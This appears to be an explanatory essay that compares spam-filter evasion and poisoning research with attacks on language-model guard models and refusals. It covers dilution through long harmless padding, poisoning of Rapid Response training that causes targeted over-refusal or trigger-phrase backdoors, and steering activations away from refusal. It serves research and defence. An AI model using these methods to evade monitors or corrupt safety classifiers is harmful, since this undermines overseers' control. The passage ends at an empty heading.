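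*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result beyond linear filters to any classifier whose accepted or blocked messages form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside it. The number of tests is still polynomial, and for linear classifiers it is lower than with Lowd and Meek's method. Lowd also reports finding similar weaknesses, in 2013 work with Stevens, in some classifiers that combine several linear ones.

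Vorobeychik and Li proved more generally that if a defender can efficiently learn a filter of a certain kind from labelled messages, an attacker can copy it by using the same learning method on messages labelled by the filter itself. The attacker's task is easier because some filter of that kind is guaranteed to match the labels perfectly. In tests on Enron mail, this worked better for support vector machines than for naive Bayes, because the better learning method was also better at copying.

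The copy is accurate only on average, on messages like those the attacker collected. It could still be wrong about heavily padded spam, which may be rare in that collection. The result also assumes that the attacker knows what kind of model to train. Unlike ACRE, it therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacker can evade the filter with little change to the message, but it undermines the hope that a more complicated filter will be safe merely because its boundary is hard to describe.

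### Anticipating the disguise

A defender who can predict how a spammer will disguise a message can train the filter to account for the disguise. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spammer and a defender who uses a naive Bayes filter. The defender loses a little when spam is delivered and a lot when legitimate mail is blocked. The spammer gains when spam is delivered, but each change to the message reduces that gain.

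The spammer moves first, assuming that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes. Suppose spam $x$ has log-odds $\text{LO}(x)$, which exceed the threshold by $\text{gap}(x)$. The spammer looks for the disguised version $x'$ with the lowest total cost of changes, $W(x,x')$, that closes the gap:

$$\min_{x'} W(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{LO}(x)-\text{LO}(x') \geq \text{gap}(x)$$

If even the cheapest disguise costs more than a delivered spam is worth, the spammer sends the original. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can find the cheapest disguise by adding good words, strongest first, until the message gets through. When the costs differ, finding the cheapest disguise is NP-hard, but rounding the log-odds gives an approximate solution quickly.

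The defender then revises the filter's estimate of how likely each message is to come from a spammer. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability of receiving $x'$ from a spammer is the total probability of all the spams that would end up as $x'$:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The probabilities for legitimate mail stay the same, because legitimate senders have no reason to disguise their messages. A message that falls just below the old threshold and contains several of the strongest good words now looks suspicious, because a spammer making as few changes as possible would produce such a message. A legitimate message that used to score just above the threshold now looks less suspicious, because a spammer would have disguised it.

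Dalvi and colleagues tried this on the LingSpam collection, which has 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages. With a blocked legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as a missed spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spams and blocked two legitimate messages. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message, naive Bayes missed all 481. The revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the revised filter missed 164 spams and the ordinary one missed 408.

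The recovery was almost complete, but the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter assumed. Each side knew the other's costs and rewards, the spammer knew the filter's weights, and the training data were clean. The spammer also didn't know that the filter had changed. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that such knowledge was unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek found the assumptions unrealistic, so they studied attackers who have to learn by testing.

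Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the same objection to most of the game theory that followed, because attackers take care to hide their aims and abilities. They propose that the defender instead assign probabilities to what those aims and abilities might be. In their test, adding one good word to each spam raised the share that naive Bayes missed from 19% to 50% on average, though the result varied a lot between runs.

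Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning a new naive Bayes model of the filter each time. The revised filter beat ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides' strategies never stabilized. Words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam and stopped being good words, so the spammer dropped them. They then began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them in the following round.

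### Choosing a filter that the spammer will see

In Dalvi's game, the defender has the last move. A real filter has to be in place before the spam arrives, and the spammer can test it before deciding what to send. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, used a model that fits this order better. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Here the defender commits to the filter's weights $w$, and the sender then changes the messages. If $D_w$ is the set of messages that best serves the sender once the weights are known, the defender chooses

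$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \text{cost}_{\text{defender}}(w, D_w)$$

If several responses are equally good for the sender, the defender plans for the worst of them.

Instead of using the Stackelberg model, a defender could prepare for a sender who wants to do as much damage to the filter as possible. But spammers want to make money, and preparing for pure malice can make a filter needlessly cautious. The defender could also look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. This approach assumes that the equilibrium is unique and that both sides move at once, so it fails if the spammer can test the filter first. The Stackelberg model makes neither assumption, but it still requires the defender to know what the sender is trying to minimise and to assume the sender will do it well.

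Problems of this form are very hard to solve in general. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by assuming that the sender can adjust every feature by any amount, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The sender's best response is then to shift each feature in proportion to its weight. A real sender can't adjust words by fractions, because an email either contains "meeting" or doesn't.

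Even so, the resulting filters did well on real email. Brückner and Scheffer used four collections, trained on samples of 400 messages from the oldest mail in each, and tested on all the later mail. Their best version beat ordinary logistic regression significantly in 57 comparisons and lost in 5. Against an earlier filter based on a Nash equilibrium, it won 16 and lost 14, so planning for a sender who has seen the filter helped little more than planning for one who hasn't. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training mail increased.

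However, no spammer had tested these filters. The later messages reflected years of general change in spam, including spammers' responses to whatever filters they faced. The experiment is decent evidence that planning for an opponent helps a filter keep working as spam changes, but it doesn't show how well the filter would withstand someone running First-N on it.

### Where testing fits among attacks

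Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems by three properties. One is whether the attacker influences the training data (a causative attack) or only looks for weaknesses in the finished system (an exploratory attack). Another is whether the attacker wants to get harmful items through, which violates the system's integrity, or to cause so many errors that people stop using it, which violates its availability. The table shows how these two properties combine for a spam filter.

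| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Teach the filter to accept some kind of spam | Teach it to block so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off |
| Exploratory | Find words that get spam through | Find messages that the filter gets wrong and exploit them to cause many errors |

The remaining property is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one message or person to indiscriminate attacks, where any success is enough. Good word attacks, whether passive or active, are exploratory attacks on integrity. Poisoning, which means sending messages meant to corrupt the training data, is causative.

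Barreno and colleagues also suggested how a defender might respond to testing, though they called these ideas speculative. Systematic testing produces many similar messages close to the threshold, so a sudden cluster there could be a warning sign. First-N fits this pattern because it sends thousands of messages that differ by a single word. They compared looking for such clusters to detecting port scans, in which intruders check a computer for open connections, and noted that port scan detection had become an arms race of its own. A defender could also feed the attacker misleading verdicts or keep details of the filter secret. Secrecy is harder to maintain when many people use the same filter, because anyone with a copy can test it in private.

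### A refusal is also a verdict

A chatbot's user sees a refusal within seconds, whereas a spammer normally gets no reply from a filter and has to set up an account behind it to see how it classifies messages. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that a system that answers "Request denied" lets an attacker work out what it will accept.

An attacker can learn more when the system reveals more than its verdict. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes decision-based attacks, which use only the verdict, from score-based attacks, which also use the classifier's confidence. Lowd and Meek's attacks were decision-based, so hiding the score would not have stopped them. With a score, an attacker could have seen a word's effect even when the verdict stayed the same, and wouldn't have needed to find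 the threshold first. A chatbot's refusal usually comes without a score, but an explanation or a partial answer can reveal more than a yes or no.

The ACRE theorems apply to linear classifiers, and a language model isn't one, so they don't establish how many tests a chatbot would withstand. Vorobeychik and Li's argument doesn't depend on linearity, but it gives no useful figure for a model of this size either. A defender can still calculate how long a given number of tests would take. If a service allowed 50 requests a day, 3,083 tests would take one account about two months and ten accounts about six days. A limit on queries therefore gives little protection unless the service also limits how many accounts one person can use. And if a developer publishes the weights of a guard model, attackers can test their own copy as often as they like.

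Limiting feedback is harder for a chatbot than for an email filter, which can drop spam without telling the sender. Someone whose harmless request is refused needs to know, if only to rephrase it. A service can't report refusals to these users without also reporting them to attackers.

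## Can spam corrupt what the filter learns?

Diluting a message affects only how the filter classifies that message, because the filter's weights stay the same. Poisoning alters the mail the filter learns from, which changes the weights and so affects later messages from everyone, including legitimate senders.

The same padded spam can both evade a filter and corrupt what it learns. Suppose spammers fill their advertisements with ordinary office words, and users report the ones that get through. When the filter next trains on those reports, "meeting" and "attached" appear in more spam than before, so they become weaker evidence of legitimate mail. The padding then works less well, but a real message about a meeting scores closer to the spam threshold. The damage depends on the words. Obscure dictionary words had already become evidence of spam in Lowd and Meek's filters, which did little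 harm because legitimate senders seldom use them. Ordinary words appear in everybody's mail, so a change in how the filter weighs them affects more real messages.

### The dispute over whether it worked

When Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence in 2006, he noticed that people's opinions tended to favor the kind of filter they sold or had designed. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words could defeat Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that added words had little effect, and Graham, who had designed one, agreed. The two sides were also partly discussing different attacks. Graham-Cumming separated type I attacks, which try to get spam delivered, from type II attacks, which make the filter treat innocent words as evidence of spam so that it blocks legitimate mail.

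The best evidence for type II came from a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They added common English words to the spam they used for training and testing a filter, then measured its precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. At 67%, one in three messages classified as spam is legitimate. Graham-Cumming examined the data and found that the filter had become more likely to classify messages as spam. This matters because precision can also fall when a filter catches less spam, which padding in the test messages could have caused. Stern and colleagues suggested ignoring common words, or giving a more neutral score to any word an outsider could guess.

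Graham-Cumming also tried his own poisoning attack, meant to get spam delivered. He flooded a naive Bayes filter with spam messages whose bodies contained a single random eight-letter word. The filter retrained automatically on its own verdicts, so each message raised its count of spam without raising the count for any real spam word. This made real spam words look rarer in spam than they were. The share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, or about 3,400 messages for each. Purging rare words from the filter's database would have stopped the attack. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

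### A hundred messages against SpamBayes

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, described an attack that required much less effort. They assumed that an organisation periodically retrains SpamBayes on the mail it receives, and that an attacker can send messages that end up in the training set labelled as spam. This is a modest assumption because the messages really are spam. The attacker could write any text in the body but could not freely choose the headers.

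Let $s(w)$ be the share of the training spam that contains the word $w$, and $h(w)$ the share of the training ham that contains it. SpamBayes gives the word a raw spam score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

The filter then moves the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a default value and combines up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a score for the message.

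Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a client's name appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam. Its raw score is 0.05. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the name, the score rises to 0.83, and the name becomes evidence of spam. The same attack on a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spams raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.23. Poisoning therefore does the most damage to fairly rare words. These include the names and work terms that Graham had expected to protect a personal filter, if the attacker can guess them.

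An attacker loses nothing by adding more words. Each word's score depends only on its own counts, and raising one word's score never lowers the score of a message. Nelson and colleagues treat the attacker's problem as choosing the attack message $a$ that gives the next legitimate message the highest spam score on average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_m p(m)\,\text{score}(m \mid a)$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability, given what the attacker knows, that the next legitimate message will be $m$, and $\text{score}(m \mid a)$ is the spam score of $m$ after the filter trains on $a$. An attacker who knows nothing about the next message should include every word in the language, which is the dictionary attack. If the attacker knows what the message will contain, they need only include its words, and this is called the focused attack.

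For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues used either a 98,568-word English dictionary or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussions. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000 (1%), the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing by keeping such a filter on, and a user who turns it off receives all the spam.

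The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message contained a whole dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this but thought people would notice the number of messages more readily than the number of tokens. A filter that rejected enormous messages might have stopped this version, though an attacker could have responded with shorter lists.

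The focused attack does not need such bulk. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who tries to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the rival's name, products and employees. They tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, with 5,000 messages in the original training set. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target, SpamBayes changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who sent 100 messages and guessed half the words succeeded 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the scores of guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

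### Vetting the training mail

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), estimates how much a message would harm the filter before the filter learns from it. They trained a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the message being tested, and compared the results on 50 others, repeating this five times with different samples. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two values caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spams.

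RONI failed completely against the focused attack. The attack targets one message that hasn't arrived yet, so a test on past mail may show no harm. The test also takes a lot of computation because it trains several filters for every message it checks, though filters this small train quickly.

The other defence resets the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the messages and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all the spam as unsure rather than as spam, even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set.

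Graham-Cumming's conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for the dictionary attack, which RONI stopped in a small trial, but not for the focused attack, which needed a few hundred messages and got past RONI's vetting.

### Attacks on working filters

Nelson and colleagues allowed the attacker to add only messages labelled as spam. Spammers who can also get spam labelled as legitimate can reach the inbox more directly, and *Misleading Learners*, a follow-up chapter by the same group, adds an attack that gets spam delivered. Spammers have tried something similar against Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", but doesn't say whether any of them succeeded.

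Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and refusing to launch one that fails on a fixed set of known examples. The security company Kaspersky tested similar checks on a neural network that uses technical email headers to quarantine suspicious mail. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the company's researchers poisoned the training data so that the model would quarantine all mail from one chosen business.

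The attack worked once poisoned messages exceeded about 5% of the data. For a model trained on 100 million emails, that would be 5 million messages, which monitoring would probably notice. When the researchers added a marker, a timestamp matching the new model's release date, 0.1% was enough. Precision and recall (the share of spam caught) hardly changed in either case because one business sends a tiny part of all mail. The test data also contained the same proportion of poisoned messages, so the model's mistakes about that business counted as correct.

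Comparing the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail worked better. The distance between the two sets of scores exposed the poisoning, except when the timestamp was a year in the future, because no message in the test could trigger that version of the attack.

### When guard models learn from attacks

Attackers can poison a guard model only if its developer trains it on material they can influence. Anthropic appears to do this to some extent. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company expects to improve its classifiers using feedback from real deployments. An archived version of its *Privacy Policy* lets it use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Trust and Safety team. Anthropic also invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. But in May 2025 it described its guard models as "trained on synthetic data",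 according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering, and attackers don't write that data directly.

Attackers may still supply the examples from which a guard model's training data is generated. In Rapid Response, a developer collects a few jailbreaks that got past the guard model, has a language model write variants of them, and retrains the guard model on the variants. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could poison this process by submitting specially prepared jailbreaks. The researchers report that Anthropic, where one of them works, uses the method in its safeguards. As in the SpamBayes attacks, the attacker could influence only the examples labelled harmful. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, on 3,000 variants and 3,000 harmless requests. Eighteen poisoned submissions were enough to produce about 1% of this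 training set.

The poisoning caused over-refusal on subjects the attacker chose. Across five targeted subjects, the guard model wrongly flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% on other subjects. The rate was 98% for professional law and 47% for high school biology. Without poisoning, the rates were close to zero. In another test, the guard model flagged 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude. An attack on ordinary requests in general, the counterpart of the dictionary attack, produced false positive rates of 39% to 50% when poisoned examples made up 5% of the training set.

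Huang and colleagues could also poison the guard model in the other direction, so that it missed up to 96% of harmful requests containing a harmless phrase the attacker had chosen. In effect, the poisoning created a very strong good word for the attacker to use later. Lopsided training data can produce a similar weakness without an attacker. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) studies guard models that judge a model's answers. It finds that in two training collections, answers to harmful prompts are almost always labeled harmless if they contain refusal wording. Guard models then learn to treat that wording as a sign of safety.

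Two defences helped. Huang and colleagues had another language model screen the submissions, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They also replaced the model that writes the variants with one trained to resist manipulation, which cut false positives on professional law from 98% to zero. But their attack used fixed texts, and they expected an adaptive attack to do better.

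Checking the guard model's overall flag rate would catch some of this damage. If legal questions made up 1% of traffic, flagging 98% of them would raise the flag rate by almost one percentage point. That would be obvious in a system like Cunningham and colleagues', which flags 0.05% of traffic. But if the attacker targeted a topic found in one request in 100,000, the rate would rise by only 0.001 points. To notice the damage, the developer would have to check that topic separately, which they may have no reason to do.

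Trusted examples are less helpful when they are corrupted. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) tests a defence that uses harmless versions of harmful requests as a reference. Over-refusal was 2% with a clean reference set and stayed below 17% with up to three quarters of the set corrupted, but rose to 58% when the whole set was corrupted.

These results all come from laboratory tests, and there seems to be no public report of anyone poisoning a deployed guard model. None of the experiments tested whether the problem can arise by accident, when a guard model learns from padded harmful requests and starts flagging harmless text that resembles the padding.

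### Poisoning the model's own refusals

An attacker can also target the main model's refusals. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added refusals on a harmless topic to the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of requests on that topic. With 12% poisoned, older models refused roughly 90% of requests on the targeted topics, while refusals on other harmless topics stayed at around 2%. This is the closest counterpart to the focused attack, but the attacker has much more power than a spammer. They write both the request and the refusal, and might publish the resulting add-on for others to install.

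Ordinary users have less control, though some developers train models on their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user's prompts and votes could teach a model with 7 billion parameters false facts or insecure coding habits. A few hundred interactions in a training set of about 2,000 were enough. The researchers didn't test refusal, but votes could plausibly weaken it as well as strengthen it, much as "not spam" reports can weaken a filter. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) documents one case of a real user giving positive feedback on jailbroken answers, though the user may not have been trying to change the model.

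### Does more clean data help?

A few hundred poisoned documents can corrupt a language model even when its training set is huge. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a particular trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

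The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. However, the added examples were harmless instructions. The examples that most directly contradict the poison are harmful requests followed by a refusal, and their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute the poison, but leaves open whether relevant clean data would.

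The SpamBayes formula suggests that more ordinary mail might weaken some attacks. If a word appears only in attack messages, $h(w)$ is zero and the raw score is 1 however much other mail there is. Only the number of attack messages matters, as with a trigger phrase. But if legitimate senders use the word too, more mail adds evidence that the word is legitimate. With ten times as much mail of both kinds, the same 101 attack messages would raise the score of the client's name from 0.05 to 0.36 instead of 0.83. Kaspersky's results fit this pattern, since poisoning a company's ordinary mail took about fifty times as much data as poisoning it with a rare timestamp.

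Over-refusal on a common subject such as law resembles the case of the client's name more than that of the trigger phrase, because people often ask harmless legal questions. A guard model trained on many such questions, correctly labelled, should be harder to poison than the one Huang and colleagues trained on 3,000 harmless requests of all kinds. Souly and colleagues tested only behaviour that depended on a trigger, and didn't test whether it would survive realistic safety training afterwards. Nobody yet knows how many poisoned examples it would take to make a large, well-trained guard model refuse an ordinary subject.

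## Does harmless text dilute refusal in the same way?

A language model has no list of word weights like a spam filter's, so if harmless text also weakens its refusal, the cause may be different. Guard models offer the clearest evidence because, like spam filters, they only classify text, and researchers can measure the score behind each classification.

### Guard models miss harmful text in long inputs

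Chen and colleagues tested guard models by hiding short pieces of text in long ones. They took the short pieces from 17 public safety datasets, which label each piece safe or unsafe, and the surrounding text from English Wikipedia. To keep the Wikipedia text harmless, they discarded any passage that at least one of several guard models flagged. Each test input contained one short piece and enough Wikipedia text to reach a set length, from 256 to 32,768 words. The correct verdict was the label of the short piece.

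The test covered 15 configurations, since some models have both a strict and a loose setting. Padding the text from 256 to 32,768 words raised the guards' average false negative rate, the share of harmful text they missed, by 50 percentage points. Their average false positive rate, the share of harmless text they flagged, rose by only about 1 point.

The averages hide large differences. The table shows six of the configurations, with all figures in percent.

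| Guard model | Harmful caught, 256 words | Harmful caught, 4,096 words | Harmful caught, 32,768 words | Harmless passed, 256 words | Harmless passed, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84 | 81 | 69 | 81 | 80 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 87 | 50 | 67 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88 | 80 | 33 | 85 | 95 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 26 | 15 | 92 | 98 |
| ShieldGemma | 41 | 7 | 0 | 96 | 100 |
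| WildGuard | 86 | 14 | 0 | 84 | 57 |

ShieldGemma labelled every input of 16,384 words or more as safe. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard also became more lenient with both harmful and harmless pieces, as we would expect if padding lowered every score. At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no valid verdict. Chen and colleagues counted these as errors whatever the correct label was, so part of WildGuard's collapse was a general breakdown rather than greater leniency. Not every guard got steadily worse. Nemotron Guard V2, for example, caught 17% of harmful pieces at 4,096 words and 25% at 32,768.

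The effect also occurs with text other than encyclopedia articles. When Chen and colleagues padded the text with real chatbot conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia, the share of harmful pieces that six of the guards caught fell by 41, 35 and 33 percentage points, respectively.

### Dilution or sheer length?

Padding makes the harmful text a smaller part of the input, but it also makes the input longer, and models may perform worse on long inputs. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled some inputs with copies of the harmful piece instead of Wikipedia text. The guards caught 85.4% of these inputs at 256 words and 67.5% at 32,768. With Wikipedia padding, the rate had fallen from 76.0% to 25.1%. About a third of the loss therefore occurred even without harmless text, and dilution is the most likely cause of the rest.

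A weakness of the control is that a hundred copies of a harmful request give a guard many chances to catch it. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They gave six guards inputs of 8,192 words or more but blocked attention to everything except the harmful piece and the standard text that frames every input. Detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of Wikipedia text visible instead of the harmful piece, detection fell to 24.0%, so shortening the visible text was not enough to raise it. The guards still flagged about a quarter of the inputs when the harmful piece was hidden, so some of their flags on the full inputs may also have been unrelated to that piece.

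Other researchers put more weight on length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) reports that the vulnerability of general language models depended mainly on context length, even when the added text was meaningless. But a request of fixed size takes up a smaller share of a longer text, so dilution could also explain this result. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well general language models pick out the harmful sentences in a text. As the researchers added harmless sentences, the models found fewer of the harmful ones and wrongly picked out more of the harmless ones. The researchers describe this as a clean test of dilution, but the inputs also became longer, so length could explain the result too.

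### How attention spreads out

The usual explanation for dilution lies in softmax, the calculation that makes attention weights sum to 1. The model gives each token in view a raw score, takes the exponential and divides by the total. In a simplified case, suppose that $h$ harmful tokens all have a raw score $d$ higher than that of $n$ harmless tokens. The harmful tokens then receive this share of the attention:

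$$\text{share} = \frac{h\,e^{d}}{h\,e^{d} + n}$$

If 50 harmful tokens have an advantage of 3, each gets about 20 times the weight of a harmless token. Together they get about 83% of the attention when there are 200 harmless tokens, but only about 3% when there are 32,000, even though their raw scores haven't changed. Their advantage would have to rise from 3 to about 8 to bring their share back to 83%. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that, in general, the advantage needed to keep a given share grows with the logarithm of the length.

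A real model makes many such calculations in parallel at every layer, in units called attention heads, and some heads give much more weight to harmful text than others do. Chen and colleagues averaged over all the heads to measure attention from the last token of the input, where the guard produces its verdict, to the harmful piece. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 across six guards. It falls by a factor of 27 in the simplified example, so attention to the harmful text held up fairly well in the real guards, but they often failed to detect it anyway. When copies of the harmful piece replaced the padding, attention to it rose.

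The guards' scores followed the same pattern. With padding, the margin of "unsafe" over "safe" shrank in all six guards, and in several it fell below zero for many harmful pieces, so the guards judged those pieces safe. With copies, the margin did not generally fall. Chen and colleagues then compared 48 combinations of guard and length. Even after adjusting for length, guards with more attention on the harmful piece tended to have larger margins (a correlation of 0.65), and those with larger margins tended to catch more harmful pieces (0.83). They say these results are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but don't prove it.

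They also took the 5% of heads in each guard that most consistently favoured the harmful text and multiplied those heads' attention to it by up to eight. Detection rose by at most 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that attention in these heads affects the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the detection the guards had lost. The rest of the loss may come from other heads, or from something other than attention. Scoring the text in segments, which makes the harmful part a larger share of each input, recovered much more of the lost detection.

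Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was built from and found that largely these same heads already favoured the harmful text in the original model. Safety training had mainly strengthened them. A guard therefore seems to find harmful text with the same mechanism that a language model uses to find anything in a long input.

That mechanism also fails on tasks unrelated to safety. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues trained a small model to find the document that answers a question (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, 2026). It succeeded 95.8% of the time when the collection was about 45,000 tokens long and 0.2% when it was about a million. At one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual attention heads still picked out the right document more often than the model named it, so some of the information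 was there, but too little of it reached the answer.

### Competition for attention is not a negative weight

An example with invented numbers, simpler than any real guard, shows how this could resemble a good word attack. Suppose a guard's margin is +4 for the harmful text alone and −2 for the padding alone, and its margin for both together is the average of the two, weighted by attention. With the attention shares from the earlier example, the margin is +3.0 with 200 harmless tokens and −1.8 with 32,000. The verdict changes at about 2,000 harmless tokens.

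Adding good words can lower a naive Bayes score without limit, whereas padding in the averaging example can only pull the margin towards the padding's own margin. Padding with a margin of zero would weaken the evidence of harm but never change the label from harmful to safe. But ordinary text has a negative margin, because a useful guard has to label it safe, so enough of it can change the label and an attacker needs no special list of good words.

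The choice of padding mattered little in Chen and colleagues' tests, whereas the choice of words mattered a great deal for Lowd and Meek's filters. Some of Chen and colleagues' inputs used Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the hidden piece, and others used random passages. The guards caught slightly more harmful pieces among related passages, by an average of 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length.

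Chen and colleagues suggest that this small difference arises because a related topic keeps the model's representation of risk active. The spam mechanism could also explain it, since passages on a related topic may contain more words that count as evidence of harm, or fewer that count as evidence of safety. None of these experiments compares text chosen as strong evidence of harmlessness with neutral text of the same length, so we don't know how much a well-chosen paragraph could add to the effect of dilution.

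The guards also differ from a filter that only counts words, which gives the same score wherever the spammer puts the padding. They were better at catching a harmful piece at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, and the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. This pattern is common when language models handle long text, including when they search it for harmless facts.

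Dilution in guard models therefore works more like averaging over tokens than like adding up negative weights. A few strong words could be enough to get past a spam filter, but it took thousands of words of padding before most of the guards in the table missed most of the harmful text they had caught at 256 words.

### Is there one refusal score to dilute?

A model's own refusal is harder to study because it has no built-in score. The closest substitute comes from the refusal direction $r$, which is the model's average activations for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones. For a new request with activations $x$, the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far the activations point towards refusal. If this number decided whether the model refused, it would work much like a spam score, and dilution would mean lowering it with padding.

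There is some evidence that padding weakens signals of this kind. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that long harmless reasoning shifted reasoning models' attention away from the harmful tokens and diluted their internal safety signals. The models then carried out requests they should have refused.

But one direction doesn't account for all of refusal, especially in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that refused all 100 harmful requests in their test set. They pushed its activations away from refusal under several conditions:

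| Activations | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed away from refusal | The original one, kept fixed | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| Left alone | Taken from the pushed run | 48% |

The original chain of thought partly restored the refusal, and a compliant one removed much of it even without the push. This model's refusal therefore depends on the text it has written as well as on its activations. A spam filter, by contrast, doesn't add its own text to a message before it decides. The chain of thought also makes dilution harder to predict, because it may restate that the request is harmful, close to where the answer begins, or it may add more harmless text.

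Yang and colleagues tested only this one model, but *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports an even clearer result for a larger one, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the direction measured at the end of the request reversed only 4% of refusals. Removing a different direction, averaged over the chain of thought, stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only because it made the output incoherent. Joad and colleagues likewise found that parts of the refusal mechanism remained after they removed one direction.

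A larger drop in a model's internal harm signal does not reliably produce more compliance. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) measured how closely a model's activations matched a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Effective jailbreaks of many kinds lowered this measure in most of the models, but the size of the drop had no clear relationship to how often a jailbreak succeeded. In a spam filter, by contrast, a bigger drop in the score gets more spam through. The study covers jailbreaks in general, and padding with harmless text might behave more regularly.

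### Padding can raise refusal too

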